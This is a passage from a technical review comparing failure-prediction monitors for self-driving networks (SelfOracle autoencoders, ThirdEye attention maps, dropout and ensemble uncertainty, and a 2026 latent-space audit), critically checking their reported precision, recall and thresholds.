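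The false-alarm rates also leave out much of the time the alarm was on. Stocco and colleagues remove any false-alarm windows that directly follow a first alarm, reasoning that the first alarm would already have started a response. The convolutional autoencoder, which raised no alarms at ε = 0.01, kept 16,242 failure-free windows under the altered conditions, while the variational autoencoder kept 8,649 at ε = 0.05. If the missing 7,593 windows were all continuing false alarms, as the rule implies, the variational autoencoder's alarm was on in about 53% of the failure-free windows.

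Counting runs of alarms is reasonable for estimating how often a driver would be interrupted. But a detector whose alarm is on half the time will catch about half of the crashes by chance, so a recall of 77% in bad weather is much less impressive than it looks next to 11.9%. The removal must also have raised the published AUROC of 0.924, because a detector with a recall of 77% and alarms in 53% of failure-free windows can't have an AUROC above 0.88.

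Stocco and colleagues also moved the failure window up to 60 frames, or about six seconds, ahead of the crash, and the detector did only slightly worse. They warn that this may be due to the tracks, where the injected conditions change smoothly and are present almost all the time. If a car crashed in heavy rain, for example, it was already raining heavily six seconds earlier. The result therefore shows that SelfOracle can detect dangerous weather early, but it provides little evidence about whether SelfOracle can predict when the car will crash in that weather.

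### Other autoencoders and DeepRoad

Stocco and colleagues compared SelfOracle with the input check from DeepRoad, a 2018 tool for testing driving networks. DeepRoad extracts features from each image with VGG19, a network trained on everyday photographs, and compresses them to three numbers. It then measures how far these numbers are from those of the most similar training images. DeepRoad's code was not available, so Stocco and colleagues wrote their own version, which used 3,000 training images instead of the original 600.

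The table shows the results for all three driving models together. Recall and false-alarm rates are for ε = 0.05, except in the last column.

| Detector | AUROC | Average precision | Recall | False alarms, altered conditions | False alarms, normal driving | Recall at ε = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variational autoencoder | 0.924 | 0.320 | 77.0% | 11.9% | 4.6% | 55.9% |
| Simple autoencoder | 0.907 | 0.312 | 72.4% | 10.6% | 5.2% | 59.7% |
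| Deep autoencoder | 0.911 | 0.301 | 55.9% | 6.1% | 4.5% | 11.0% |
| Convolutional autoencoder | 0.864 | 0.255 | 3.6% | 0.5% | 2.2% | 0% |
| LSTM | 0.915 | 0.329 | 9.8% | 0.7% | 0% | 3.5% |
| DeepRoad | 0.799 | 0.159 | 32.7% | 9.7% | 5.4% | 20.9% |

The LSTM has the highest average precision but catches fewer than one failure in ten. It ranks the windows about as well as the variational autoencoder, but its threshold is far too high. Stocco and colleagues treat the low false-alarm rates in normal driving as evidence that the gamma distribution fits the errors well. At ε = 0.05, the measured rate is close to the expected 5% for the variational and simple autoencoders but practically zero for the LSTM. Even the close matches are hard to interpret, because ε applies to single frames and the measured rates apply to smoothed scores over windows of 30 frames.

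The simple autoencoder did about as well as the variational one and was very efficient to run. DeepRoad caught fewer than half as many failures as either, with a similar false-alarm rate. It was also slow and needed a lot of memory, which Stocco and colleagues attribute to the size of the feature matrix it has to compress. DeepRoad's features come from a network trained on everyday photographs, so they may not capture what is unusual on a road, and reducing them to three numbers discards most of the information they do contain.

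### A score that ignores the driving model

The main objection to reconstruction error is that it depends only on the image, as the example of the tyre labelled as road showed. Stocco and Tonella (2021) acknowledge in *Confidence-driven Weighted Retraining for Predicting Safety-Critical Failures in Autonomous Driving Systems* that the score does not depend on how the main model is behaving.

The results for the three driving models show the consequence. The table gives the variational autoencoder's figures at ε = 0.05.

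| Driving model | Failure windows | Recall | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAVE-2 | 196 | 76.0% | 304 | 32.9% |
| Epoch | 209 | 75.6% | 331 | 32.3% |
| Chauffeur | 121 | 81.0% | 392 | 20.0% |

Chauffeur had far fewer failures than the other two driving models, probably because it was better at driving in bad weather. The detector could not adjust for this and raised slightly more false alarms, so a smaller share of its alarms were real. If the driving model improves further, precision will keep falling unless someone changes the detector.

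Chauffeur's results show that SelfOracle can raise false alarms over unfamiliar but harmless images. The test contains almost no failures in familiar scenes, so it can't show how often SelfOracle would miss them. Stocco and colleagues trained the driving models until they could complete several laps in normal conditions without crashing, and then created failures by changing the weather and the light. The recall of 77% therefore applies only to failures that come with unfamiliar images.

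The design also leaves out an obvious baseline, an ordinary rain sensor and light sensor. These might have predicted many of the failures, since nearly all of them happened in rain, snow, fog or darkness. SelfOracle would be worth the computing power it uses only if it predicted failures better than these sensors.

Chen and colleagues make the reconstruction error depend on the driving model. They argue that an autoencoder trained on whole images needlessly learns to reproduce details that don't affect steering, such as the shape of clouds or the colour of shop signs. Their autoencoder instead reconstructs the driving model's saliency map, computed with VisualBackProp, the method Mohseni and colleagues used to predict steering errors. If the driving model detects none of the lane edges it learned to recognise, the map becomes garbled and hard to reconstruct.

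They also replace squared error with structural similarity, which compares small patches of the original image x and the rebuilt image y:

SSIM = (2μₓμᵧ + c₁)(2σₓᵧ + c₂) / [(μₓ² + μᵧ² + c₁)(σₓ² + σᵧ² + c₂)]

Here μ is the average brightness of a patch, σ² is its variance, σₓᵧ is the covariance of the two patches, and c₁ and c₂ are small constants that prevent division by zero. The score is 1 for identical patches. Brightening every pixel equally barely lowers the score because the variances and the covariance stay the same, but random noise lowers it more because it raises the variance without raising the covariance. In their example, a noisy image and a brightened one had nearly the same squared error (91.7 and 90.6), but structural similarities to the original of 0.64 and 0.98.

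After training on real driving in California, this method classified every test image from an indoor model-car track as novel. This test is easy because the two places look nothing alike. Stocco and Tonella make the same point about experiments that train on city streets and treat motorways as unfamiliar. Chen and colleagues state that they do not try to determine whether the steering angle is correct, so even with saliency maps their method detects novelty rather than failure.

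Reconstruction error needs no record of failures, because an autoencoder can learn from the driving model's own training images, without labels or access to the model's internals. Stocco and colleagues argue that developers can't know the unexpected conditions in advance, because otherwise they would use them to train a better driving model. A supervised error predictor has to learn from past failures, so it may not react to a kind of weather that none of them involved. When labelled failures are available, though, a supervised predictor can do better. In the 2026 lidar study by Yatbaz and colleagues, even the one-frame version of their predictor beat a score based on distance from failure-free training frames.

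### Why an autoencoder can rebuild unfamiliar images well

Using reconstruction error as a novelty score assumes that unfamiliar images are harder to rebuild. Bouman and Heskes (2025), in *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable*, prove that this assumption can fail completely. Their simplest case is a linear autoencoder, which has no curved or kinked functions between its layers. If its code contains d numbers, it learns to project each input onto the flat d-dimensional surface that lies as close as possible to the training data. It reproduces any input on that surface exactly, however far the input is from any training example.

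The proof takes one line. Let V be a matrix whose d columns are perpendicular directions of length one that span the surface. For data centred on zero, the autoencoder rebuilds an input a as aVVᵀ. Any point on the surface has the form a = cVᵀ for some list of d numbers c, and because VᵀV is the identity matrix,

aVVᵀ = cVᵀVVᵀ = cVᵀ = a

The reconstruction error is zero, and c can be as large as one likes.

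Suppose each input is a pair of numbers, and in all the training examples the two numbers are equal and lie between −5 and 5. An autoencoder with a one-number code learns the diagonal line. It rebuilds (1, 2) as (1.5, 1.5), with a mean squared error of 0.25. It rebuilds (1000, 1000) with zero error, even though that input is much further from the training data.

Bouman and Heskes show that a simple nonlinear network can also rebuild inputs far from its training data exactly. Many networks use ReLU units, which pass positive values on unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. Outside the range of the training data, the output of such a network can continue in a straight line and match distant inputs. They also tested small nonlinear autoencoders on two-dimensional artificial data and report similar failures on real images. When the training data form separate clusters, an autoencoder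 may also rebuild inputs that lie between two clusters and resemble neither.

Other researchers have proposed different causes, which Bouman and Heskes review. An autoencoder with too large a code may learn to copy its input, or unfamiliar images may share edges and textures with familiar ones. Remedies such as a memory of normal examples limit the problem, but they make the network more complicated and worse at rebuilding normal images.

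Darkness may lower reconstruction error even when the driving scene is unfamiliar. If a linear autoencoder with no offset terms receives an image at half the brightness, the rebuilt image is also half as bright. Every pixel error halves and the mean squared error falls to a quarter, so the unfamiliar night image looks more normal than the same scene by day. The effect may be weaker in SelfOracle, whose autoencoders are nonlinear and whose error did rise above the threshold in heavy rain at night. But squared error still depends on brightness and contrast, and fog reduces contrast too.

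Stocco and Tonella explain that a large code may let the autoencoder rebuild unfamiliar images, so that it misses failures, while a small code may make it rebuild normal images badly and cause false alarms. SelfOracle's variational autoencoder compressed each image to two numbers, which Stocco and Tonella later judged too few.

### Retraining the detector on its false alarms

Stocco and Tonella trace many of SelfOracle's false alarms in normal driving to parts of the track that are rare in the training data. The autoencoder reconstructs these views poorly, even though the driving model handles them well enough. They propose letting the detector learn from its mistakes while the car drives.

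When the detector raises an alarm, the system checks how well the driving model is doing. It measures either the model's uncertainty, using Monte Carlo dropout with 128 passes through the network, or the car's distance from the centre of the road. If the uncertainty is low, or the car is close to the centre, the alarm was probably false, so the system stores the image and later retrains the autoencoder with it. The images need no labels because an autoencoder's target is its own input.

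They compared two ways of retraining. The first discards some of the well-rebuilt images and duplicates the false alarms. In their example, keeping half of 2,314 well-rebuilt frames and using 26 false alarms twice gives a training set of 1,209 frames. The second gives each image a weight based on its reconstruction error, so badly rebuilt images count for more. Weighting removed more false alarms on average and had less effect on the scores of images that were already rebuilt well.

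The table shows the results of weighted retraining with distance from the road centre as the check, averaged over the three tracks. False alarms are counted in frames over a two-lap drive in sunshine. Recall is for failures in rain, with alarms up to three seconds before the failure.

| Numbers in the code | False alarms before | False alarms after | Recall before | Recall after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
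| 2 | 156 | 60 | 66% | 72% |
| 4 | 152 | 25 | 81% | 91% |
| 8 | 162 | 6 | 83% | 95% |
| 16 | 154 | 8 | 88% | 95% |

Even without retraining, a variational autoencoder with a code of 16 numbers caught many more failures than one with a code of two, with about the same number of false alarms. The original SelfOracle results therefore probably understate how well a variational autoencoder can detect failures on these tracks. The idea that larger codes miss more failures did not hold in this range.

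Retraining greatly reduced false alarms, but the detector was tested on the same tracks, in the same sunshine, as when its mistakes were collected. The result shows that retraining can fill gaps in the training data, but not that the detector would adapt to a new town, where the actual false-alarm rate is most likely to differ from the tolerated one. The recall figures also rest on few failures. On the Jungle track, every recall after retraining is a multiple of 4%, which suggests that there were only 25 failures. When rain was the only unfamiliar condition, predictions also got worse more than four seconds ahead, whereas the first study had found little decline at six seconds.

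Retraining is risky because the detector learns to treat as normal whatever the driving model seems to handle. If the car drives through light fog without trouble and the autoencoder learns to rebuild foggy images, the detector may give no warning in thicker fog, where the model fails. Stocco and Tonella did not see this in their experiments but say that it needs more study. The result also depends on how reliable the check on the driving model is. Dropout can give a low uncertainty estimate when the model is wrong. A car that can measure its distance from the road centre accurately enough to correct the detector could use that measurement directly as an alarm.

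## Autoencoders, attention maps and uncertainty compared on the same simulator

Two later studies used the Udacity simulator to test SelfOracle against detectors based on how driving networks respond to an image. In *ThirdEye* (2022), Stocco, Nunes and colleagues scored maps of the pixels that influence steering. In *Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification* (2024), Grewal, Tonella and Stocco scored uncertainty and compared their detector with both SelfOracle and ThirdEye. Stocco helped develop all three detectors, so the studies share recordings and trained networks but are not independent checks on one another.

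The driving model in both is DAVE-2, a small lane-keeping network that turns one camera image into a steering angle between −25° and +25°. The car travels at a constant 30 mph.

### Turning a map of influential pixels into a score

ThirdEye first calculates how much the steering angle f(x) would change if each pixel of the image x changed slightly:

h(x) = ∂f(x)/∂x

This derivative can fluctuate sharply between nearly identical images. SmoothGrad, an existing method, therefore adds random noise to n copies of the image and averages the results:

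ĥ(x) = [h(x + noise₁) + h(x + noise₂) + … + h(x + noiseₙ)] / n

Stocco and colleagues used 20 copies with a noise level of 20% and called the result an attention map. In their example of normal driving, the map's bright areas follow the lane. A few seconds before the car leaves the road, much of the brightness has moved to the background.

They tried three ways of reducing a map to one number:

- the average brightness of the map
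- the average change in brightness since the previous map, on the theory that unstable maps indicate an unsure network
- the reconstruction error of a variational autoencoder trained on maps from normal driving, much as Chen and colleagues had done with a different kind of map

Stocco and colleagues expected attention maps to be dimmer and more scattered during bad driving, but ThirdEye raises an alarm when a map's average brightness is above a threshold. That alarm caught most failures, so the maps apparently got brighter. This could happen if the software scales every map to the same maximum, because scattered attention then produces a higher average.

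The formula for the change over time also seems incomplete. As printed, it averages signed pixel differences, so increases and decreases cancel out. If a four-pixel map goes from (4, 4, 0, 0) to (0, 0, 4, 4), the attention has moved completely but the score is zero, whereas the average absolute difference would be 4. The program probably uses absolute values, since the published scores are all positive.

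For each window of about a second, ThirdEye takes either the highest or the mean score. Like SelfOracle, it sets its threshold by fitting a gamma distribution to scores from normal driving. The threshold allows false alarms in 5% of normal windows. Taking the highest score instead of the mean raised F3, the F-beta score with β = 3, from 61% to 85% for the change-over-time score, and by more for the other two scores. The choice among the three scores mattered far less, as all of them reached 83% to 85% with the highest value.

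### Faults that the image does not show

Stocco and colleagues collected two kinds of failure. For the first, a healthy DAVE-2 drove 51 laps in unfamiliar weather or light. The 21 "extreme" laps came from the SelfOracle data and included large changes in brightness. The 30 "moderate" laps kept the normal lighting and added rain, snow or fog at ten intensities.

For the second kind, faulty networks drove in familiar sunny conditions. These networks came from DeepCrime, a mutation testing tool for neural networks. In mutation testing, testers deliberately put faults into a program. DeepCrime's faults imitate real development mistakes, such as wrongly labelled training images or a badly chosen learning rate. Stocco and colleagues discarded the faulty networks, or mutants, that failed constantly from the start, and kept 20 laps driven by the rest.

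If a healthy network and a mutant approach the same right-hand bend and receive the same image, SelfOracle computes the same reconstruction error for both, even if the healthy network steers right and the mutant drives straight on. No threshold on that error can distinguish them. SelfOracle can react only once the mutant has drifted far enough to give the camera an unusual view.

In one recorded failure, a mutant missed a right-hand bend. SelfOracle's error passed the threshold only after the car had left the road, while ThirdEye's score rose a few seconds earlier. Across all the mutants, SelfOracle caught 97% of failures one second ahead, but only 70% two seconds ahead and 54% three seconds ahead. An image-only detector can therefore catch a faulty network, but often too late to prevent the failure.

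Adejumo, Ankalkope and colleagues (2026), in *Action-Conditioned VLM Monitoring for Autonomous Vehicle Semantic Anomalies*, found a similar limit with a much newer kind of detector. They used a vision-language model to judge 235 generated video clips in which the same kind of scene could contain either good or bad driving. When the model judged the video alone, it caught 53.6% of the bad driving. When the model first predicted the right action and the detector compared this with the car's movement, the detector caught 77.3%, but the false-alarm rate also rose from 7.2% to 12.0%.

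### The claim that ThirdEye predicts 98% of failures

The table shows precision, then recall, each averaged over alarms one, two and three seconds ahead. All the detectors use the highest score in each window.

| Detector | Extreme weather | Moderate weather | Mutants | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ThirdEye, average brightness | 39% / 90% | 44% / 78% | 82% / 100% | 55% / 89% |
| ThirdEye, change over time | 30% / 100% | 34% / 96% | 69% / 100% | 44% / 99% |
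| ThirdEye, reconstruction error | 27% / 89% | 34% / 98% | 69% / 100% | 44% / 96% |
| SelfOracle | 23% / 87% | 23% / 98% | 48% / 74% | 31% / 86% |

Using its change-over-time score, ThirdEye predicted 98% of failures three seconds ahead, as the abstract claims, compared with 75% for SelfOracle. But its precision was only 44%, or about five false alarms for every four correct ones. This version was also the best of six versions of ThirdEye on the same failures.

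The mutants make the precision higher than it would be with rarer failures. They caused 66% of the 349 failures in only 20 laps, or about 11 or 12 a lap, while the weather caused about two a lap, so almost any detector would have had higher precision on the mutants.

ThirdEye may also achieve perfect recall on mutants because a fault changes the network's attention maps throughout the drive. Stocco and colleagues set the threshold using maps from the healthy network, so these changes could raise alarms on safe stretches as well as before failures. They suggest that recall barely changes with warning time because the mutants are always rather uncertain. If so, ThirdEye would be useful for detecting that a network is faulty, but less useful for predicting when the fault will cause a crash.

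ThirdEye's published comparison with SelfOracle appears to contain a copying error. The paper lists SelfOracle's F3 on extreme weather as 33%, but a precision of 23% and a recall of 87% give 68%. It also lists the same three values, 33%, 32% and 33%, for the version of SelfOracle that uses mean scores, even though that version has different precision and recall. Replacing 33% with 68% reduces ThirdEye's average F3 advantage from the reported 49% to about 24%.

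### Dropout and ensembles on the same failures

ThirdEye's developers had dismissed uncertainty methods as generally too computationally demanding for real-time use, and objected that they require retraining or modifying the driving model. *Evaluating Uncertainty Quantification in End-to-End Autonomous Driving Control* (2018) had earlier described Monte Carlo dropout as a simple, real-time method. Grewal and colleagues measured its accuracy and how much computation it needs.

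The researchers trained new DAVE-2 networks on more than 32,000 images of sunny driving. For dropout, they added a dropout layer between each pair of layers and tried rates from 5% to 35%, with 2 to 128 passes per image. Networks with rates above 40% couldn't complete a lap. For ensembles, they trained 138 networks and combined them into 30 ensembles of 2 to 120 networks each. They kept only networks that could drive several laps in normal conditions without crashing or leaving the road.

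They reused the recordings from the ThirdEye study but counted 265 failures. The table gives precision, recall and F3, again averaged over the three warning times.

| Detector | Extreme weather | Moderate weather | Mutants | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dropout, 32 passes | 22 / 96 / 71% | 26 / 83 / 67% | 63 / 95 / 90% | 37 / 92 / 76% |
| Ensemble of 5 | 42 / 100 / 87% | 91 / 89 / 89% | 100 / 92 / 93% | 78 / 94 / 90% |
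| Ensemble of 10 | 42 / 100 / 87% | 96 / 92 / 93% | 100 / 95 / 95% | 79 / 96 / 92% |
| Ensemble of 50 | 100 / 100 / 100% | 91 / 90 / 90% | 98 / 93 / 93% | 96 / 94 / 94% |
| SelfOracle | 72 / 95 / 92% | 44 / 84 / 76% | 65 / 57 / 57% | 60 / 79 / 75% |
| ThirdEye | 19 / 94 / 66% | 12 / 75 / 47% | 43 / 95 / 84% | 24 / 88 / 66% |

The study's introduction states a "6–15%" increase in failures detected. These figures are percentage points, since recall was 94% for the ensembles of 5 and 50, 88% for ThirdEye and 79% for SelfOracle. The relative increases are about 7% over ThirdEye and 19% over SelfOracle.

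The claim that ensembles caught most failures "without any false alarms", even with few networks, is only partly true, because every ensemble in the table raised false alarms in at least one test. The ensemble of 5 had 100% precision on mutants, and on moderate weather up to two seconds ahead. In extreme weather its precision was 42%, or about 1.4 false alarms for every correct one. The ensemble of 50 raised no false alarms in extreme weather, but it raised some on mutants and in moderate weather when predicting three seconds ahead.

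Increasing the number of networks from 5 to 10 raised F3 slightly on moderate weather and mutants but not in extreme weather. Increasing it from 10 to 50 helped only in extreme weather and slightly lowered F3 in the other two tests. The extreme-weather test is small (Grewal and colleagues give its size as 7 simulations in one place and 21 in another), so a few difficult laps may account for the rise in precision from 42% to 100%.

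More dropout passes didn't improve F3, which was 76% with 32 passes, 73% with 64 and 74% with 128. The best dropout rate was 5%, the lowest tested, so a lower rate might have worked better. Dropout's F3 was not statistically significantly different from SelfOracle's, but the ensembles had a statistically significant advantage over both older detectors.

A detector can also get a high F3 by raising many alarms. An alarm that is always on has a recall of 100%, and its precision equals the share of windows that precede a failure. If that share were 24%, this alarm would match dropout's average F3 of 76%. Neither study reports the share or includes a constant alarm as a baseline.

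### Why SelfOracle and ThirdEye changed places

ThirdEye outperformed SelfOracle in 2022, but in 2024 its average F3 was 66%, below SelfOracle's 75%. In extreme weather, SelfOracle's precision rose from 23% to 72%, although its autoencoder had not changed.

One reason is that Grewal and colleagues corrected the window length by calculating each recording's actual frame rate. The earlier study used 15-frame windows for every recording, but the recordings came from computers that ran at different frame rates, so 15 frames covered different amounts of time.

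They also chose a different threshold for each detector. The thresholds now allowed false alarms in 1% of normal windows for SelfOracle and dropout, 0.1% for the ensembles and 5% for ThirdEye. With one-second windows, these rates would mean 36, 3.6 and 180 false alarms per hour of normal driving. ThirdEye's low precision is therefore partly due to its looser threshold, although that threshold gave it the best F3.

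Grewal and colleagues picked these thresholds by comparing F3 on the test failures, which makes the scores optimistic. They also used those failures to pick the best dropout and ensemble configurations from dozens of candidates, while each older detector had only one configuration. The ensembles did well at every threshold tested, so the choice of threshold probably doesn't explain their lead. It matters more for dropout, which got worse at the stricter thresholds.

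Each test also set its threshold on a single sunny lap of normal driving. A 0.1% rate means one false alarm per thousand one-second windows, which take almost 17 minutes to record. A lap is probably much shorter than that, so the rate depends on the fitted gamma curve being accurate far into its tail. Neither study reports how often the detectors raised false alarms on new sunny laps.

Both studies use SelfOracle with its original latent code of two numbers. Stocco and Tonella had already found that a version with a longer code catches more failures, so the ensembles might have had a smaller lead over that version.

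### How early the alarms come

At 30 mph, the car covers about 40 metres in three seconds, which Grewal and colleagues consider enough to avoid a failure in the simulator. One second would often be too short for a surprised human driver. The next table gives precision and recall, averaged over the three kinds of failure, at the shortest and longest warning times.

| Detector | One second ahead | Three seconds ahead |
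|---|---|---|
| Dropout, 32 passes | 39% / 98% | 34% / 83% |
| Ensemble of 5 | 81% / 100% | 71% / 84% |
| Ensemble of 10 | 81% / 100% | 77% / 88% |
| Ensemble of 50 | 100% / 100% | 89% / 84% |
| SelfOracle | 67% / 94% | 53% / 64% |
| ThirdEye | 25% / 93% | 24% / 82% |

When predicting failures three seconds ahead, the ensemble of 5 has a recall only two percentage points higher than ThirdEye's, but its alarms are about three times as likely to be correct. Its recall advantage over SelfOracle grows to 20 points.

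In extreme weather, the ensembles' recall doesn't fall when they predict failures three seconds ahead instead of one. As with SelfOracle's original results, this is weak evidence that they can predict failures early, because the conditions change slowly. Moderate weather is a better test. In those conditions, the recall of the ensemble of 5 falls from 100% one second ahead to 70% three seconds ahead, and the ensemble of 50 does no better.

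### Whose uncertainty the ensembles measured

Grewal and colleagues describe their detector as using the driving network's own uncertainty. But they took the failures from existing recordings and calculated uncertainty with new networks they had trained, so the uncertainty that triggered the alarm apparently did not come from the networks that steered the car off the road.

Ensembles of healthy networks caught 92% to 95% of the mutants' failures, even though they, like SelfOracle, receive only the camera images and have no access to a mutant's weights. The images must therefore contain enough information to predict most of these failures, probably because a drifting car gives the camera unusual views and the healthy networks disagree about how sharply to steer back. SelfOracle's weakness on mutants would then come mainly from its score, which may hardly change when the road shifts slightly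 in the image, and not from its lack of access to the driving network.

A healthy ensemble could also expose a mutant more directly. If the five networks agree on steering 10° right and the mutant steers straight ahead, the 10° difference is a warning, even if the ensemble's spread is zero. Grewal and colleagues didn't test this.

In a real car, the driving network and the ensemble would usually learn from the same data, so a fault in that data could affect all of them. Suppose five networks learn from wrong labels to steer 2° in a bend that needs 12°. They might output 1.8°, 1.9°, 2.0°, 2.1° and 2.2°. The variance is only 0.02, so no alarm would sound, even though every network is wrong by about 10°. The mutant test can't measure how often this happens, because the ensembles didn't contain the mutants' faults.

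The missed failures in moderate weather also don't show whether the networks share mistakes. Three seconds before a failure, the networks may have agreed on the wrong steering angle, or on the right one while the car was still driving safely. Testing this would require letting the ensemble drive and comparing the spread of its predictions with its steering error before each failure.

### What uncertainty costs to compute

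The earlier worry about computing cost turned out to be wrong for small ensembles of this network. Grewal and colleagues timed each detector on an ordinary eight-core processor, without using the graphics card:

- The ensemble of 5 took 2.5 milliseconds per image and the ensemble of 50 took 17.7.
- Dropout took 13.6 milliseconds with 32 passes and 46.9 with 128.
- SelfOracle took 12.8 milliseconds.
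- ThirdEye took 105 times as long as the ensembles. If this refers to the ensemble of 5, it took about a quarter of a second, which is too slow for a camera that delivers ten images a second.

A single pass takes about the same time with either uncertainty method: 0.5 milliseconds per network for the ensemble of 5 and 0.4 milliseconds per pass for dropout with 32 passes. The small ensembles are faster overall because they need fewer predictions. ThirdEye is slow because SmoothGrad computes a gradient for each of its 20 noisy copies, and each gradient requires a backward pass through the network as well as a forward one.

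Dropout used the least memory, at 635 MB, while the ensemble of 50 used 1.37 GB. ThirdEye used 7.3 GB and SelfOracle used 27.6 GB. SelfOracle's high figure is probably due more to the test program than to the method, because SelfOracle needs only one small autoencoder.

The ensembles need little memory and computation here because each DAVE-2 network is small, at about 4.7 MB. Five copies of a much larger planner would take five times as much computation to train as one copy. They would also need five times the memory and computation on every frame, and might not fit in a car's computer. Dropout needs only one network once its rate is chosen, but Grewal and colleagues had to train a separate network for each rate they tried. *Uncertainty Quantification for AI-Driven Crash Simulation Surrogates* (2026), which compares ensembles and dropout for predicting crash simulation results, uses a form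 of dropout that avoids this by learning the rate for each layer during training.

Ahmed, Roza and Mata (2025), in *Temporal Multimodal Probabilistic Transformers for Safety Monitoring in Autonomous Driving Systems*, also found that ensembles require a lot of computation. They trained 24 versions of a network that forecasts how far a car in the CARLA simulator will stray from its lane. Ensembles made the forecasts more robust. Without calibration, which adjusts the stated uncertainty to match the actual errors, the networks made overconfident mistakes.

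### Other simulators and larger driving models

Whether a driving model fails can depend on the simulator. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) reports that in the BeamNG simulator, DAVE-2 sometimes failed by moving into the left lane and staying there when a road segment shorter than 15 metres led into a left turn. It kept to its lane in the Donkey and Udacity simulators, possibly because they draw the scene differently. A detector's recall in Udacity is therefore measured on failures that might not all occur in other simulators.

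Naziri, Lambertenghi and colleagues (2025), in *Misbehavior Forecasting for Focused Autonomous Driving Systems Testing*, tried SelfOracle in CARLA, whose streets contain other traffic. They looked for risky moments in safe drives, then altered those moments slightly to see whether the car would crash. Their own tool, Foresee, uses positions and speeds from the simulator to predict whether the paths of the car and other road users will cross. It exposed 38% more failures than SelfOracle and 129% more than random selection. Those figures imply that SelfOracle exposed about 66% more than random selection, so its score still helped to find risky moments. But SelfOracle may miss a car about to hit a pedestrian on a familiar street, because the camera images may look normal. The Udacity tests of lane keeping contain no such case.

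Uncertainty has given weaker results on larger planners, though with different methods and tests. *Centaur* (2025) used the uncertainty of Hydra-MDP, a planner tested on recorded drives from the NAVSIM benchmark. The best of several uncertainty measures flagged 62.8% of the planner's failures. Replacing the flagged paths with cautious ones lowered the overall driving score, and the drop was larger for measures that identified more failures. Centaur instead adjusts the planner's weights during the drive to reduce its uncertainty, which improved safety scores with little loss of progress. In one example, the planner was wrong but had low uncertainty, so the adjustment changed nothing.

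*Using Ensemble Diffusion to Estimate Uncertainty for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a planner that produces a range of possible paths and uses their spread as its measure of uncertainty. A simple rule based on that uncertainty raised the driving score by 1.7% in closed-loop driving in CARLA. Driving scores can't be compared with recall, because how much even a good alarm improves driving depends on the response to it.

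The Udacity comparison also lacks a supervised error predictor, although the recordings contain hundreds of labelled failures that could have trained one. *System Safety Monitoring of Learned Components Using Temporal Metric Forecasting* (2024) tests a suitable candidate on data from a DAVE-2 lane-keeping system. This predictor forecasts safety measures such as the car's distance from the centre line. In *Localized Conformal Safety Monitoring with Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving*, another detector trained on labelled examples caught 88% to 90% of unsafe paths in new CARLA scenarios. Neither study shows whether a supervised predictor would beat an ensemble on the Udacity failures. To find out, researchers would have to train it on some tracks and kinds of fault and test it on others, so that it couldn't succeed only by recognising the bends where earlier mutants had crashed.

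## Does a detector need to see inside the model? A 2026 audit

Some failure detectors, such as the activation-based detectors of missed objects, use numbers that the main model computes on the way to its answer. The argument for this is that the output is a compressed summary of the scene, so the model's internal representation may contain signs of difficulty that the output doesn't. But the developer has to find the right numbers in each model's code, and a supplier may not provide access to them.

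Advani, Hogale and Kumar tested whether this access is worth having in *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving*, a preprint from September 2026. They built failure detectors for two networks whose weights stayed fixed. LaneSegNet maps the lanes around the car from seven cameras, and VAD is an end-to-end planner that computes a path for the next three seconds. For each network they asked three questions, in this order:

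1. Does the network make larger errors when its internal representation is unusual compared with training?
2. Can a detector trained on labelled errors predict failures from the internal representation?
3. Does the internal representation improve a detector that already has the network's outputs and the car's own state, such as its speed?

A yes to question 2 doesn't imply a yes to question 3. Suppose a planner fails mostly at high speed, and its internal representation encodes the speed. A detector trained on the representation will predict failures well, but so will a detector connected to the speedometer. Giving the second detector the representation as well wouldn't improve its predictions.

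### Unusual scenes and large errors

The contrast between novelty and supervision comes from earlier work on forecasting where other road users will go. In *Joint Out-of-Distribution Detection and Uncertainty Estimation for Trajectory Prediction*, Wiederer, Schmidt and colleagues (2023) attached two detectors to one forecasting network, which describes each road user with a list of 128 numbers, h.

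Their novelty detector fits a Gaussian mixture, a weighted sum of bell-shaped clusters, to the lists from the training data. With C clusters, the score is

novelty = −log [φ₁N(h | μ₁, Σ₁) + … + φ_C N(h | μ_C, Σ_C)]

where φ is a cluster's weight, μ its centre and Σ its spread. The score is high where training examples were sparse. Wiederer and colleagues used six clusters. Their other detector is a small network trained to predict the size of the forecasting error from the same 128 numbers.

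The forecasting network was trained on drives in Moscow without rain or snow. About 27% of the test scenes came from other cities or bad weather. The novelty detector picked out these scenes better than the other methods compared, but its AUROC was only 0.568. The error predictor's AUROC was 0.523.

The error predictor beat the novelty detector when the task was to predict errors, reversing the earlier result. Wiederer and colleagues plotted the error that remained as the riskiest forecasts were rejected and measured the area under the curve, so lower is better. Rejecting forecasts at random gave 0.536 and a perfect ranking gave 0.190. The error predictor scored 0.232, which is 88% of the possible improvement over random rejection, while the novelty detector scored 0.440, or 28%.

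Another of their baselines used only the network's output, which is a probability distribution over future paths. A score based on how widely that distribution spreads reached 0.244, or 84% of the possible improvement, without any trained detector. They didn't test whether the internal numbers would add anything to this score. The 2026 audit includes that test for its two networks.

### Lane maps: the output is the better clue

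For LaneSegNet, Advani and colleagues match predicted lanes to real ones and measure the gap between each pair with the Chamfer distance, which averages the distance from each point on one line to the nearest point on the other, in both directions. A frame is a failure if the average over its matched lanes exceeds 0.5 metres. The label doesn't account for lanes that LaneSegNet missed or for predicted lanes that don't exist. The 4,439 test frames also exclude any frame without a matched lane, so the worst frames may be missing.

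The internal representations are image features from the lower half of each camera's view and bird's-eye-view features, which describe the surroundings as seen from above. The output summary consists of 167 numbers, including the confidence, length, curvature and smoothness of the predicted lanes and the distance between duplicate lanes.

| Information given to the detector | Method | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
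| Image features | Novelty | 0.679 |
| Bird's-eye-view features | Novelty | 0.729 |
| Image features | Supervised | 0.753 |
| Bird's-eye-view features | Supervised | 0.773 |
| Both kinds of internal feature | Supervised | 0.780 |
| Predicted lanes, with output summary | Supervised | 0.809 |
| Output summary | Supervised | 0.825 |
| Output summary and both kinds of internal feature | Supervised | 0.811 |

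Novelty correlates with error here, and supervised detectors predict error better than novelty does, as in the forecasting study. But the detector with the best score uses none of the model's internal features.

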